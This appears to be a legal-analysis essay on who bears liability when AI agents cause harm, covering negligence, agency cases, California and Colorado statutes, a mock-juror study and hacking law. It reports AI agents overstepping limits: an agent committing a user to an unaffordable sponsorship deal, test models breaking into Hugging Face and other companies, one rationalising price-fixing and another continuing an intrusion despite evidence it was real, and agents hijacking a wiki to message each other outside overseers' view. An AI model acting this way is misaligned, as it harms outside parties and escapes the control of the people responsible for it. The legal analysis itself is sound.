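Negligence is the simplest basis for liability because a court doesn't have to decide what an agent is. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes a principal liable for its own negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the person who acts for it. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask how a business chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored it and responded to incidents. The letting company that ignored two complaints about scalding water would lose on the last point. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects the standard to rise, so running an agent with little oversight may look reasonable today but negligent in a few years.

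The harder case is an agent that does something nobody predicted. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits such unpredictable systems. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They argue that after so many published incidents, a deployer ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things that nobody can undo. They are promoting their own registry for AI agents, but this argument rests on ordinary negligence cases and seems right. Even when harm was foreseeable, though, a firm is not negligent if it took reasonable precautions against it.

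### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight at the normal price and claim the airline's bereavement discount after the journey. The chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this, as Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice Given by Website* explains. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that Moffatt should have followed the link.

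In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It found *negligent misrepresentation*, which the law firm Lerners breaks down into five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada was negligent in making it.
4. Moffatt relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

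The case is famous for the idea that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal wrote those words, though people often attribute the argument to Air Canada. In the passage that Low (2024) quoted on a discussion list for lawyers, the tribunal noted that the airline had denied liability for its "agents, servants, or representatives" without explaining why. The tribunal used the phrase to describe what this denial seemed to imply, then rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

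The tribunal therefore treated the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own, rather than treating the chatbot as an agent in the legal sense. It found that the airline had not taken enough care over the statement. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls this an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024) calls it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, and other courts do not have to follow it.

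The reasoning works well for statements on a company's own website. It is harder to apply to an agent that emails a supplier or negotiates on another company's platform. US agency law offers three ways to attribute such acts to the business, if courts are willing to apply rules about human agents to software:

- **Actual authority.** The business told the agent to do it, for example through an instruction or a permission setting, or allowed similar acts in the past.
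- **Apparent authority.** The business behaved in a way that led the other party reasonably to believe that the agent had authority.
- **Ratification.** The business learned of an unauthorised act and knowingly accepted its benefits.

If Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop, ordered 500 candles from a supplier it had used for months, Andon Labs would have trouble denying responsibility for the order. It could more easily deny responsibility if Luna agreed to buy the supplier's company.

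### The employee analogy

A careful business may escape liability for an accident its agent causes. Suppose a pharmacy's employee carelessly sends a customer the wrong medicine. The pharmacy is vicariously liable even if it trained and supervised the employee well. If the pharmacy instead uses a carefully chosen AI agent that makes the same mistake, the customer may have no negligence claim against the pharmacy.

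Applying vicarious liability to agents would close this gap. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the policy case in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, without fully committing to it. If companies were liable for agents under the same rule as for employees doing the same job, they could not reduce their liability by replacing staff with software. Nor could they avoid it by blaming the software's autonomy, just as they generally can't by blaming an employee's.

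One objection is that an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit the wrong on which an employer's liability depends. A court could get around this by asking whether the act would have been negligent if a person had done it. This works for careless acts but less well for wrongs that require intent. Britain's 2024 Act takes the same approach to traffic infractions, but Parliament adopted it by statute, whereas a US court would have to adopt it without one.

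The analogy to human workers can also suggest that the firm is not liable. Employers control how their employees work and are liable for their mistakes. A customer who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result and is generally not liable for the contractor's mistakes. An agent that receives a goal and works out the steps looks more like a contractor. Kolt quotes a warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". The contractor rule is tolerable between humans because the victim can sue the contractor. If the contractor is an AI, the same rule could leave the victim with nobody to sue except the developer.

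It is also unclear who the employer would be. The pharmacy gave the agent its tasks, but the vendor trained it and can retrain it. Nguyen and colleagues give the employer's role to the company that offers the AI system. Kolt would drop the question of control and ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. The answer would often be the vendor if the pharmacy has three staff, and the pharmacy if it is a national chain that designed its own safeguards. The approach is sensible, but its results are hard to predict, and a small business needs to know before an accident whether to buy insurance.

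The employee analogy is most convincing for a business that uses an agent for work its staff would otherwise do. The business gets the savings, and the customer didn't choose to deal with a machine.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs in the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, argue that Workday is an agent of the employers that use its software.

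In July 2024, a federal court in California accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers using its hiring software, because it was plausible that they had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the decision relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. Greater autonomy makes liability more likely here, the opposite of its effect under the contractor rule. The court also didn't need to treat software as a legal person, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company.

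Judge Rita Lin went further in June 2026, in a ruling on California's employment discrimination law. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability had to depend on that of its customers, and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed applicants from other states to sue under the state law, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters in California.

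Applicants can sue the company that controls the software instead of each employer that used it, which could fill part of the gap that the EU AI Act leaves when one agent misbehaves for thousands of businesses. In May 2025 the court in the Workday case gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, 2025). Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a collective action (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

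The court hasn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, and the age claim could still fail. That claim relies on *disparate impact*, the theory that a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended that. According to HR Dive, Workday pointed to two federal appeals courts that have refused to let job applicants bring such claims under the age discrimination statute. The judge allowed the claim anyway and in July 2026 refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

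The theory may not extend far beyond employment. US discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, so the plaintiffs only need to show that Workday is an agent. A customer overcharged by a shop's AI agent usually has no such statute to rely on.

### What California's AB 316 bars

A California statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban covers private users as well as companies.

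Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a firm from defending itself by arguing that its agent acted alone, but leaves every other defence open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If an agent deletes a client's files, for example, the firm that used it can still argue that the vendor's faulty update caused the deletion, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the client ignored advice to keep a backup.

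The argument about foreseeability comes close to the banned defence, because "the agent decided this by itself" and "we couldn't have known that the agent would do this" often rest on the same evidence. Courts will have to separate the two without guidance from the statute. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. In September 2025, the legislature added wording to clarify this.

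AB 316 also doesn't make anyone liable, since the victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The law probably changes few results. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had won with the banned defence, and its only example of one who tried was Air Canada. The bill's author, however, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

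### The Reasonable Agent Standard

AB 316 contains no method for dividing responsibility between the user and the developer. Yao (2026) proposes one in *Acting with AI* and tests it on an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000), which Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to ban Heyneman from the event, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

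Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the step that went wrong. The log should show what the user asked for, whether the harmful step was a means to that goal, whether it stayed within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent asked before doing anything risky. The sponsorship was a means to the goal, but the user hadn't approved it. Yao applies the contractor rule here, so the developer or another company that set up the agent without safeguards would normally be liable. Heyneman would share the blame only if Heyneman had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts or payments.

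If an agent starts to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a *frolic*, the legal term for leaving the job to do something unrelated. An employer isn't vicariously liable for harm an employee causes on a frolic. Yao would likewise free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The *Reasonable Agent Standard* describes the care that Yao expects from developers. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. A developer must build in four features:

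1. **Confirmation before risky acts.** The agent has to describe the act and get approval if it is irreversible, affects other people, costs a significant amount or has legal consequences.
2. **Visible uncertainty.** The agent shows its sources and how confident it is when someone may rely on its advice.
3. **Regular checks.** The agent checks during a long task that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
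4. **Reliable logs.** The developer or deployer keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Despite its name, the standard tests whether the developer included certain features, not whether the agent behaved reasonably, as Abbott's "reasonable computer" would. That makes it closer to a product rule. It is also easier to apply, because a court can check whether a confirmation step existed without understanding the model. But a victim could lose if the agent had all four features and still behaved badly.

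### An agent left alone for five days

Suppose a garden centre tells its agent on Friday to restock for spring. The owner lets it use email and the company card, with a limit of $2,000 per order, and doesn't check on it until Wednesday.

| What the agent does | What the standard seems to require | Who is probably at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Places 14 orders of $1,500 each over the weekend, $21,000 in total | A limit on total spending, or a request to renew the permission | The developer, unless the owner turned off such a limit |
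| Finds a three-year supply contract on Monday | Approval before signing | Nobody, if the agent waits, though the offer may expire |
| Emails other garden centres on Tuesday that a supplier's plants are diseased, after misreading a web page | A check of the source and approval before sending | The developer, and the owner too if there had been warning signs |

Yao accepts that a single permission request at the start does little once an agent has been acting for some time. For example, each of the weekend's orders was within the limit, and only the total was a problem. The standard doesn't specify whether an agent must add up small acts, but the total spending caps and renewed permissions that Yao mentions would catch a series of orders like this.

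An agent that stops on Monday to ask for confirmation and waits until Wednesday for an answer is much less useful. The owner could switch to an autonomous mode, and if that choice was informed and specific, Yao would assign the owner more of the blame. But this wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent treats permission to send emails as permission to make false accusations. An owner who stays reachable and gets 60 requests over a long weekend may start approving them without reading them. Yao acknowledges this risk and notes that nobody has yet tested the standard on real users or court cases.

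Another difficulty is that the company that keeps the logs is often the one that may have to pay. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or incomplete records against the company that controlled them. That is a good rule for the supplier whose plants were healthy, because the supplier has no other way to find out what happened inside the garden centre's system.

The weakest part of the proposal is its treatment of the deployer. The longer a firm leaves an agent unattended, the more likely the agent is to drift towards a goal of its own, and that drift releases the firm from responsibility. This recreates the incentive Kolt warns about. Yao partly avoids it by counting ignored warnings against the operator, but a firm that never checks its agent won't see any warnings. Deployers should also have a duty to check on an agent at sensible intervals, which ordinary negligence law could impose.

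### Colorado's rule on relative fault

When several companies are at fault, the court also has to divide the loss. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its share of the fault. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect full compensation from any one defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, a court hearing a claim under the state's discrimination laws must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault if an automated system materially influenced the decision. The law doesn't create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place wherever existing law allows it. It applies to important decisions, such as those about jobs, made from 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)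 explains that the law replaced a broader 2024 act that had faced a federal lawsuit and criticism in a presidential executive order.

A developer is liable under this rule only if the customer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Suppose the logistics firm with 400 job applications were in Denver. If the vendor's sales video showed its office agent sorting CVs, the vendor would share liability for a discriminatory rejection. If the vendor had never suggested such a use, the firm would probably be solely liable. The EU's approach is similar, but its draft guidelines are stricter with a vendor that is merely vague about what its agent is for.

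The Colorado General Assembly also limited what the two companies can agree to between themselves. A contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's own discrimination, although either can buy insurance. A vendor therefore can't sell a biased screening tool and leave its customers to cover all the damages. The ban doesn't protect a customer that uses the tool in a way the vendor never intended, provided the vendor met its own duties under the law. It also doesn't cover other losses, such as those from a bad purchase.

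### Contracts that move the risk

Outside such rules, a contract often determines who finally pays. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over agents to be between vendors and their business customers. A customer may ask the vendor for an *indemnity*, a promise to cover its losses if the agent acts without authority or malfunctions. The vendor will try to exclude liability, cap the damages and make the customer responsible for legal compliance. Large vendors usually write the terms, so a small customer may have little choice but to accept them.

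Vendors may also require a human to supervise the agent, which can let them avoid paying even though it looks like a safety measure. If the garden centre's contract requires a person to review every order, the owner broke it by going away until Wednesday, and the vendor can refuse to cover the $21,000. A vendor deserves little sympathy if it advertises that an agent can work alone but forbids unsupervised use in its contract, and courts may scrutinise such a term if the vendor controlled the agent in practice.

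These terms don't bind outsiders, so the supplier that lost business over the false email can still sue the garden centre, the vendor or both. But if the vendor capped its liability to the garden centre at a year's fees of $3,000, and the supplier wins $80,000 from the garden centre alone, the garden centre may have to bear $77,000 of that itself.

### When one company's agent hires another's

Contracts help less when the companies have never dealt with each other. Suppose the garden centre's agent hires a second company's agent to translate the label of an imported weedkiller, and that agent hires a third company's agent to lay out the text. No human chose this combination. The printed label omits a warning, and a customer is injured.

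The customer can sue the garden centre, which sold the weedkiller, but it is hard to determine which of the other companies should contribute. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains why three existing doctrines struggle:

- **Component parts.** Product liability assumes that a manufacturer chooses the parts it assembles. The first agent's developer never chose the other two agents.
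- **Vicarious liability.** A principal has to have authorised someone to act. The garden centre authorised the first agent but may not know that the others exist.
- **Joint wrongdoers.** A court can divide the loss among several companies only with evidence of what each contributed. Unless someone recorded the text at each handoff, nobody can tell which agent lost the warning.

Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical standards agents use to communicate can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

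AB 316 bars everyone who developed, modified or used the AI from raising the autonomy defence, so Srinivasan's further criticism, that it doesn't specify which company in a chain loses the defence, seems too harsh. The gap in the statute is that it has no rule for dividing the loss between the companies, each of which can still blame the others.

Srinivasan recommends compulsory logs at every handoff, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and a clear rule on who pays. That rule could presume that the developer of the first agent, which coordinates the others, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This seems the best option, because that developer can limit which agents its product hires and refuse those that keep no records. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether deployers, including those of a coordinating agent, should be strictly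 liable. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

### An experiment with mock jurors

In most US injury trials, a jury decides each party's share of the fault. It can't assign any to an AI system, but jurors may still blame the system. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on where that blame goes. They recruited 199 people in the US through the online research platform Prolific and taught them a simple version of the legal test for fault. Each participant judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

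The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. The researchers explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law turns fault into money, and divided the fault once more with a calculator that showed what each party would pay.

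In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. They did so more often when the supplier had also contributed to the harm. One participant assigned the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

When participants could no longer blame the system, they often shifted its share of the blame to someone other than the supplier. They had blamed the system in 97 of the judgments analysed. In 71 of these (73%), they moved at least part of that blame to the victim, the user or both.

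That figure assumes that the supplier should have absorbed all of the system's share of the blame, which is debatable, especially in the two stories where the supplier had done nothing to cause the harm. The researchers therefore also used a test that counted only shifts beyond what the victim and user would get if everyone's share grew in proportion. By that test, blame moved to them in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). This lower figure is better evidence of bias against users and victims.

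If a firm uses another company's agent, jurors may add some of the machine's blame to the firm's own share, because the firm would be in the position of the study's "user". The study calls the supplier the "deployer".

The experiment has clear limits. All the participants had university degrees, and each worked alone online, without lawyers, witnesses or discussion with other jurors. The stories were short, and only a small number of judgments blamed the AI. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault again without learning that the AI couldn't bear any, so some of the changes may simply have been second thoughts.

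### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript. They assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the supplier, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second phase, they divided the system's 15% differently. The table applies their answers to a loss of $100,000 and assumes that the user has no money:

| Fault of victim, supplier and user | Victim receives under proportionate liability | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
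|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the first row, the victim loses $10,000 for their own share of the fault, which leaves $90,000. Under proportionate liability, the supplier pays its $55,000 and the victim does not recover the user's $35,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier has to pay the full $90,000 and can only try to recover $35,000 from a user who has nothing. If the user could pay, the victim would receive $90,000 under either rule.

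The third participant shifted all of the AI system's share of the blame, and some of the supplier's, to the victim and the user. Compared with the first row, this costs the victim $25,000 under proportionate liability and $15,000 under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. With a threshold of 51%, the supplier in the first row would owe $90,000 and the supplier in the second row $47,000. A difference of eight percentage points in fault would therefore cost the victim $43,000.

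Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some environmental harm. The third phase provides some evidence against the objection that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay for everything. Learning about a rule with a fault threshold moved participants across it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about rules without one.

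The proposal can still be harsh on a company that was only slightly careless. A defendant with 1% of the fault could owe $99,000 if the victim also had 1% and the main wrongdoer had no money. Some states compromise by dividing the missing share among the remaining parties, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. In the first row, the supplier would then pay 55/65 of the loss, or about $84,600. The victim would get most of the compensation, and the supplier would not have to cover the user's entire share.

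## What happens to rules that depend on intent or permission?

These rules can leave nobody responsible. Many conduct rules apply only to someone who meant to do something, knew a certain fact or lacked permission. If an AI agent deceives a buyer or enters a company's computers, there may be nobody who intended that, and the agent can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person.

Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. If a garage's AI agent invents a service history for a used van, the garage's owner may know nothing about it. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but two shops' agents might keep prices high by reacting to each other without either owner agreeing to anything. In a simulated business test, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing, which the model had earlier called unethical.

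A company has no mind, so courts usually attribute an employee's intent to it. When an AI agent replaces the employee, there may be no intent to attribute. California's AB 316 stops the company from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't establish intent.

### Break-ins during tests

The clearest examples come from AI developers' own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The developers were running these models themselves, so no customer could share the blame.

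Anthropic has published a detailed account of its own cases. In each test, a Claude model was instructed to find secret information held by a fictional target and told it had no internet access. However, a configuration error in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, as is standard in such tests. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

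If a person had done the same things, the law would probably distinguish between the three cases that Anthropic has studied in depth:

| Model | What happened | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. | Wilful blindness, which US courts can treat as knowledge |
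| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched. | A careless mistake about permission |
| An internal research model | It checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it discovered the error. | A mistake, followed by withdrawal |

A prosecutor might charge the first person but not the third. Anthropic's position is the same in all three cases, because no one at Anthropic seems to have intended a model to attack a real company.

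It is also hard to establish what a model "believed". In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and accepted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

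No court can rerun a human defendant's decision like this, so in one respect the evidence is better than in an ordinary trial. But the reruns also make the distinctions in the table less clear. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

A separate case involved a different operator. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access this time, so a configuration error can't explain what happened.

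### Was it a crime?

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Another clause covers intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the second clause could apply to a developer that disables a capable model's safeguards and tests its hacking skills on a system connected to the outside world.

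The argument relies partly on *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread across a network and caused damage without further instructions. It also draws on a 2021 case in which a carmaker's remote software update allegedly damaged a car.

Neither case fills the gap. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the statute requires intentional access, even where recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers but misjudged how much trouble it would cause. The carmaker meant to send its update. OpenAI told its models to hack, but only inside a sealed test environment, and it says it didn't know they had reached Hugging Face until afterwards.

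The defence gets weaker with each warning a company ignores. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A prosecutor could argue that the company deliberately ignored what its agents were doing, although knowing that something might happen is different from intending it.

No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order may change which cases prosecutors bring, but not what they have to prove. Britain may have the same gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the British statute dates from 1990 and raises the question of whether releasing a dangerous system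 recklessly or negligently should be an offence.

The victims could sue for negligence without proving intent. Legal experts expect most civil claims to allege negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

### Which authorities acted

Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official confirmed at a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not meet it either.

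The exclusion makes sense for a test that stays inside the laboratory, since a developer should be able to find out that a model is dangerous without filing a report each time, but much less so once the model has entered someone else's database. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

The public investigations so far concern OpenAI. California's attorney general has announced one, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama had already joined other states in a letter about the attack and that someone had alerted the FBI. It is unclear whether any authority has opened a formal investigation into Anthropic, Meta or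 Google. Anthropic has commissioned its own investigation from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and has given METR access to transcripts and staff.

### The AI Act's research exemption

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

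Anthropic says it regularly runs such tests before release, so it has a good argument that the exemption applied. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic intended these tests to stay inside one. The argument would fail for a model already on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both told EU officials about unauthorised activity by their systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). OpenAI also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed the filing but would not disclose its date. The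 date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay".

A filing doesn't prove that the Act required one. The better reading is that the exemption ends when a test affects outsiders, because its purpose is to leave research alone while nobody else is at risk. But the wording doesn't clearly support that reading, and a company facing a fine would say so. The Commission also couldn't fine model providers when Anthropic made its first three disclosures. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

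### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent may have its user's permission to enter a website but not the site owner's. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

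Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. It found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a user's permission isn't enough to authorise access that the site's owner has forbidden.

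The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The assistant couldn't be the "whoever" in the statute because it isn't a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which judges resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

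The appeals court therefore didn't decide whose permission counts. In practice, Perplexity probably doesn't break the CFAA when a user in a state the Ninth Circuit covers sends an agent like Comet's into a shop that forbids it. Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service. A customer who ignored the ban might lose their account or face a breach-of-contract claim, but few shops want to sue their customers.

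Two agents that make the same purchase could have different legal positions because of where their software runs. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because the company kept causing messages to go out on Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers and logs in to Amazon from there would look more like Power Ventures than Comet does. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry.

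The ruling is still in force. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider it. The case returns to the district court, where Amazon may yet produce better evidence of Perplexity's control. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software trade association had supported Amazon's request because it thought the decision left it very uncertain when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. Smith limited the decision to "access" under the two computer statutes and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity.

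Treating the agent as a tool works well when a user has asked for the act. Under that approach, Anthropic could not have shifted responsibility to anyone else, because it was the tool's only user. And if Comet's assistant did something that neither the user nor Perplexity wanted, again nobody would have the intent the statute requires.

### Quoine v. B2C2

A court can also look for the missing knowledge in the person who wrote the software. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which another company, B2C2, traded with an algorithm. In 2017 a fault in Quoine's software led to trades in which B2C2's algorithm sold ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

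Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. A contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But two computers had made these contracts, and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and that the programmer had acted to take advantage of this. Quoine couldn't show this, and B2C2 won.

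The court could use the programmer's knowledge because B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. The programmer had also chosen the price at which the program sold. AI agents work differently. Suppose a café's agent sees a coffee machine on sale for €89, writes in its notes that the supplier must have meant €8,900, and orders ten before anyone can correct the price. A human buyer who did this could not enforce the contract. But the agent's developer has never heard of the supplier, and the café's owner only told the agent to buy equipment cheaply. Under the majority's test, the café might keep the machines, because the only evidence that anyone noticed the mistake is in the agent's notes.

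The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, proposed a test that suits agents better. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article from the Singapore Law Review, the test was whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. The supplier would win under that test without anyone having to study the agent's notes.

### Objective standards

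Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would extend this approach across the law. They start from the view that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention may give whoever uses them immunity. They propose two remedies:

1. Where a rule needs an intention, courts should presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
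2. Where a rule requires a person to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the AI system took reasonable care.

The law already uses both techniques. Contract law, for instance, interprets a promise as a reasonable person would understand it, whatever the speaker privately meant. Stricter rules for humans would be just as strict for AI agents, so a firm that replaced a financial adviser with an agent would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

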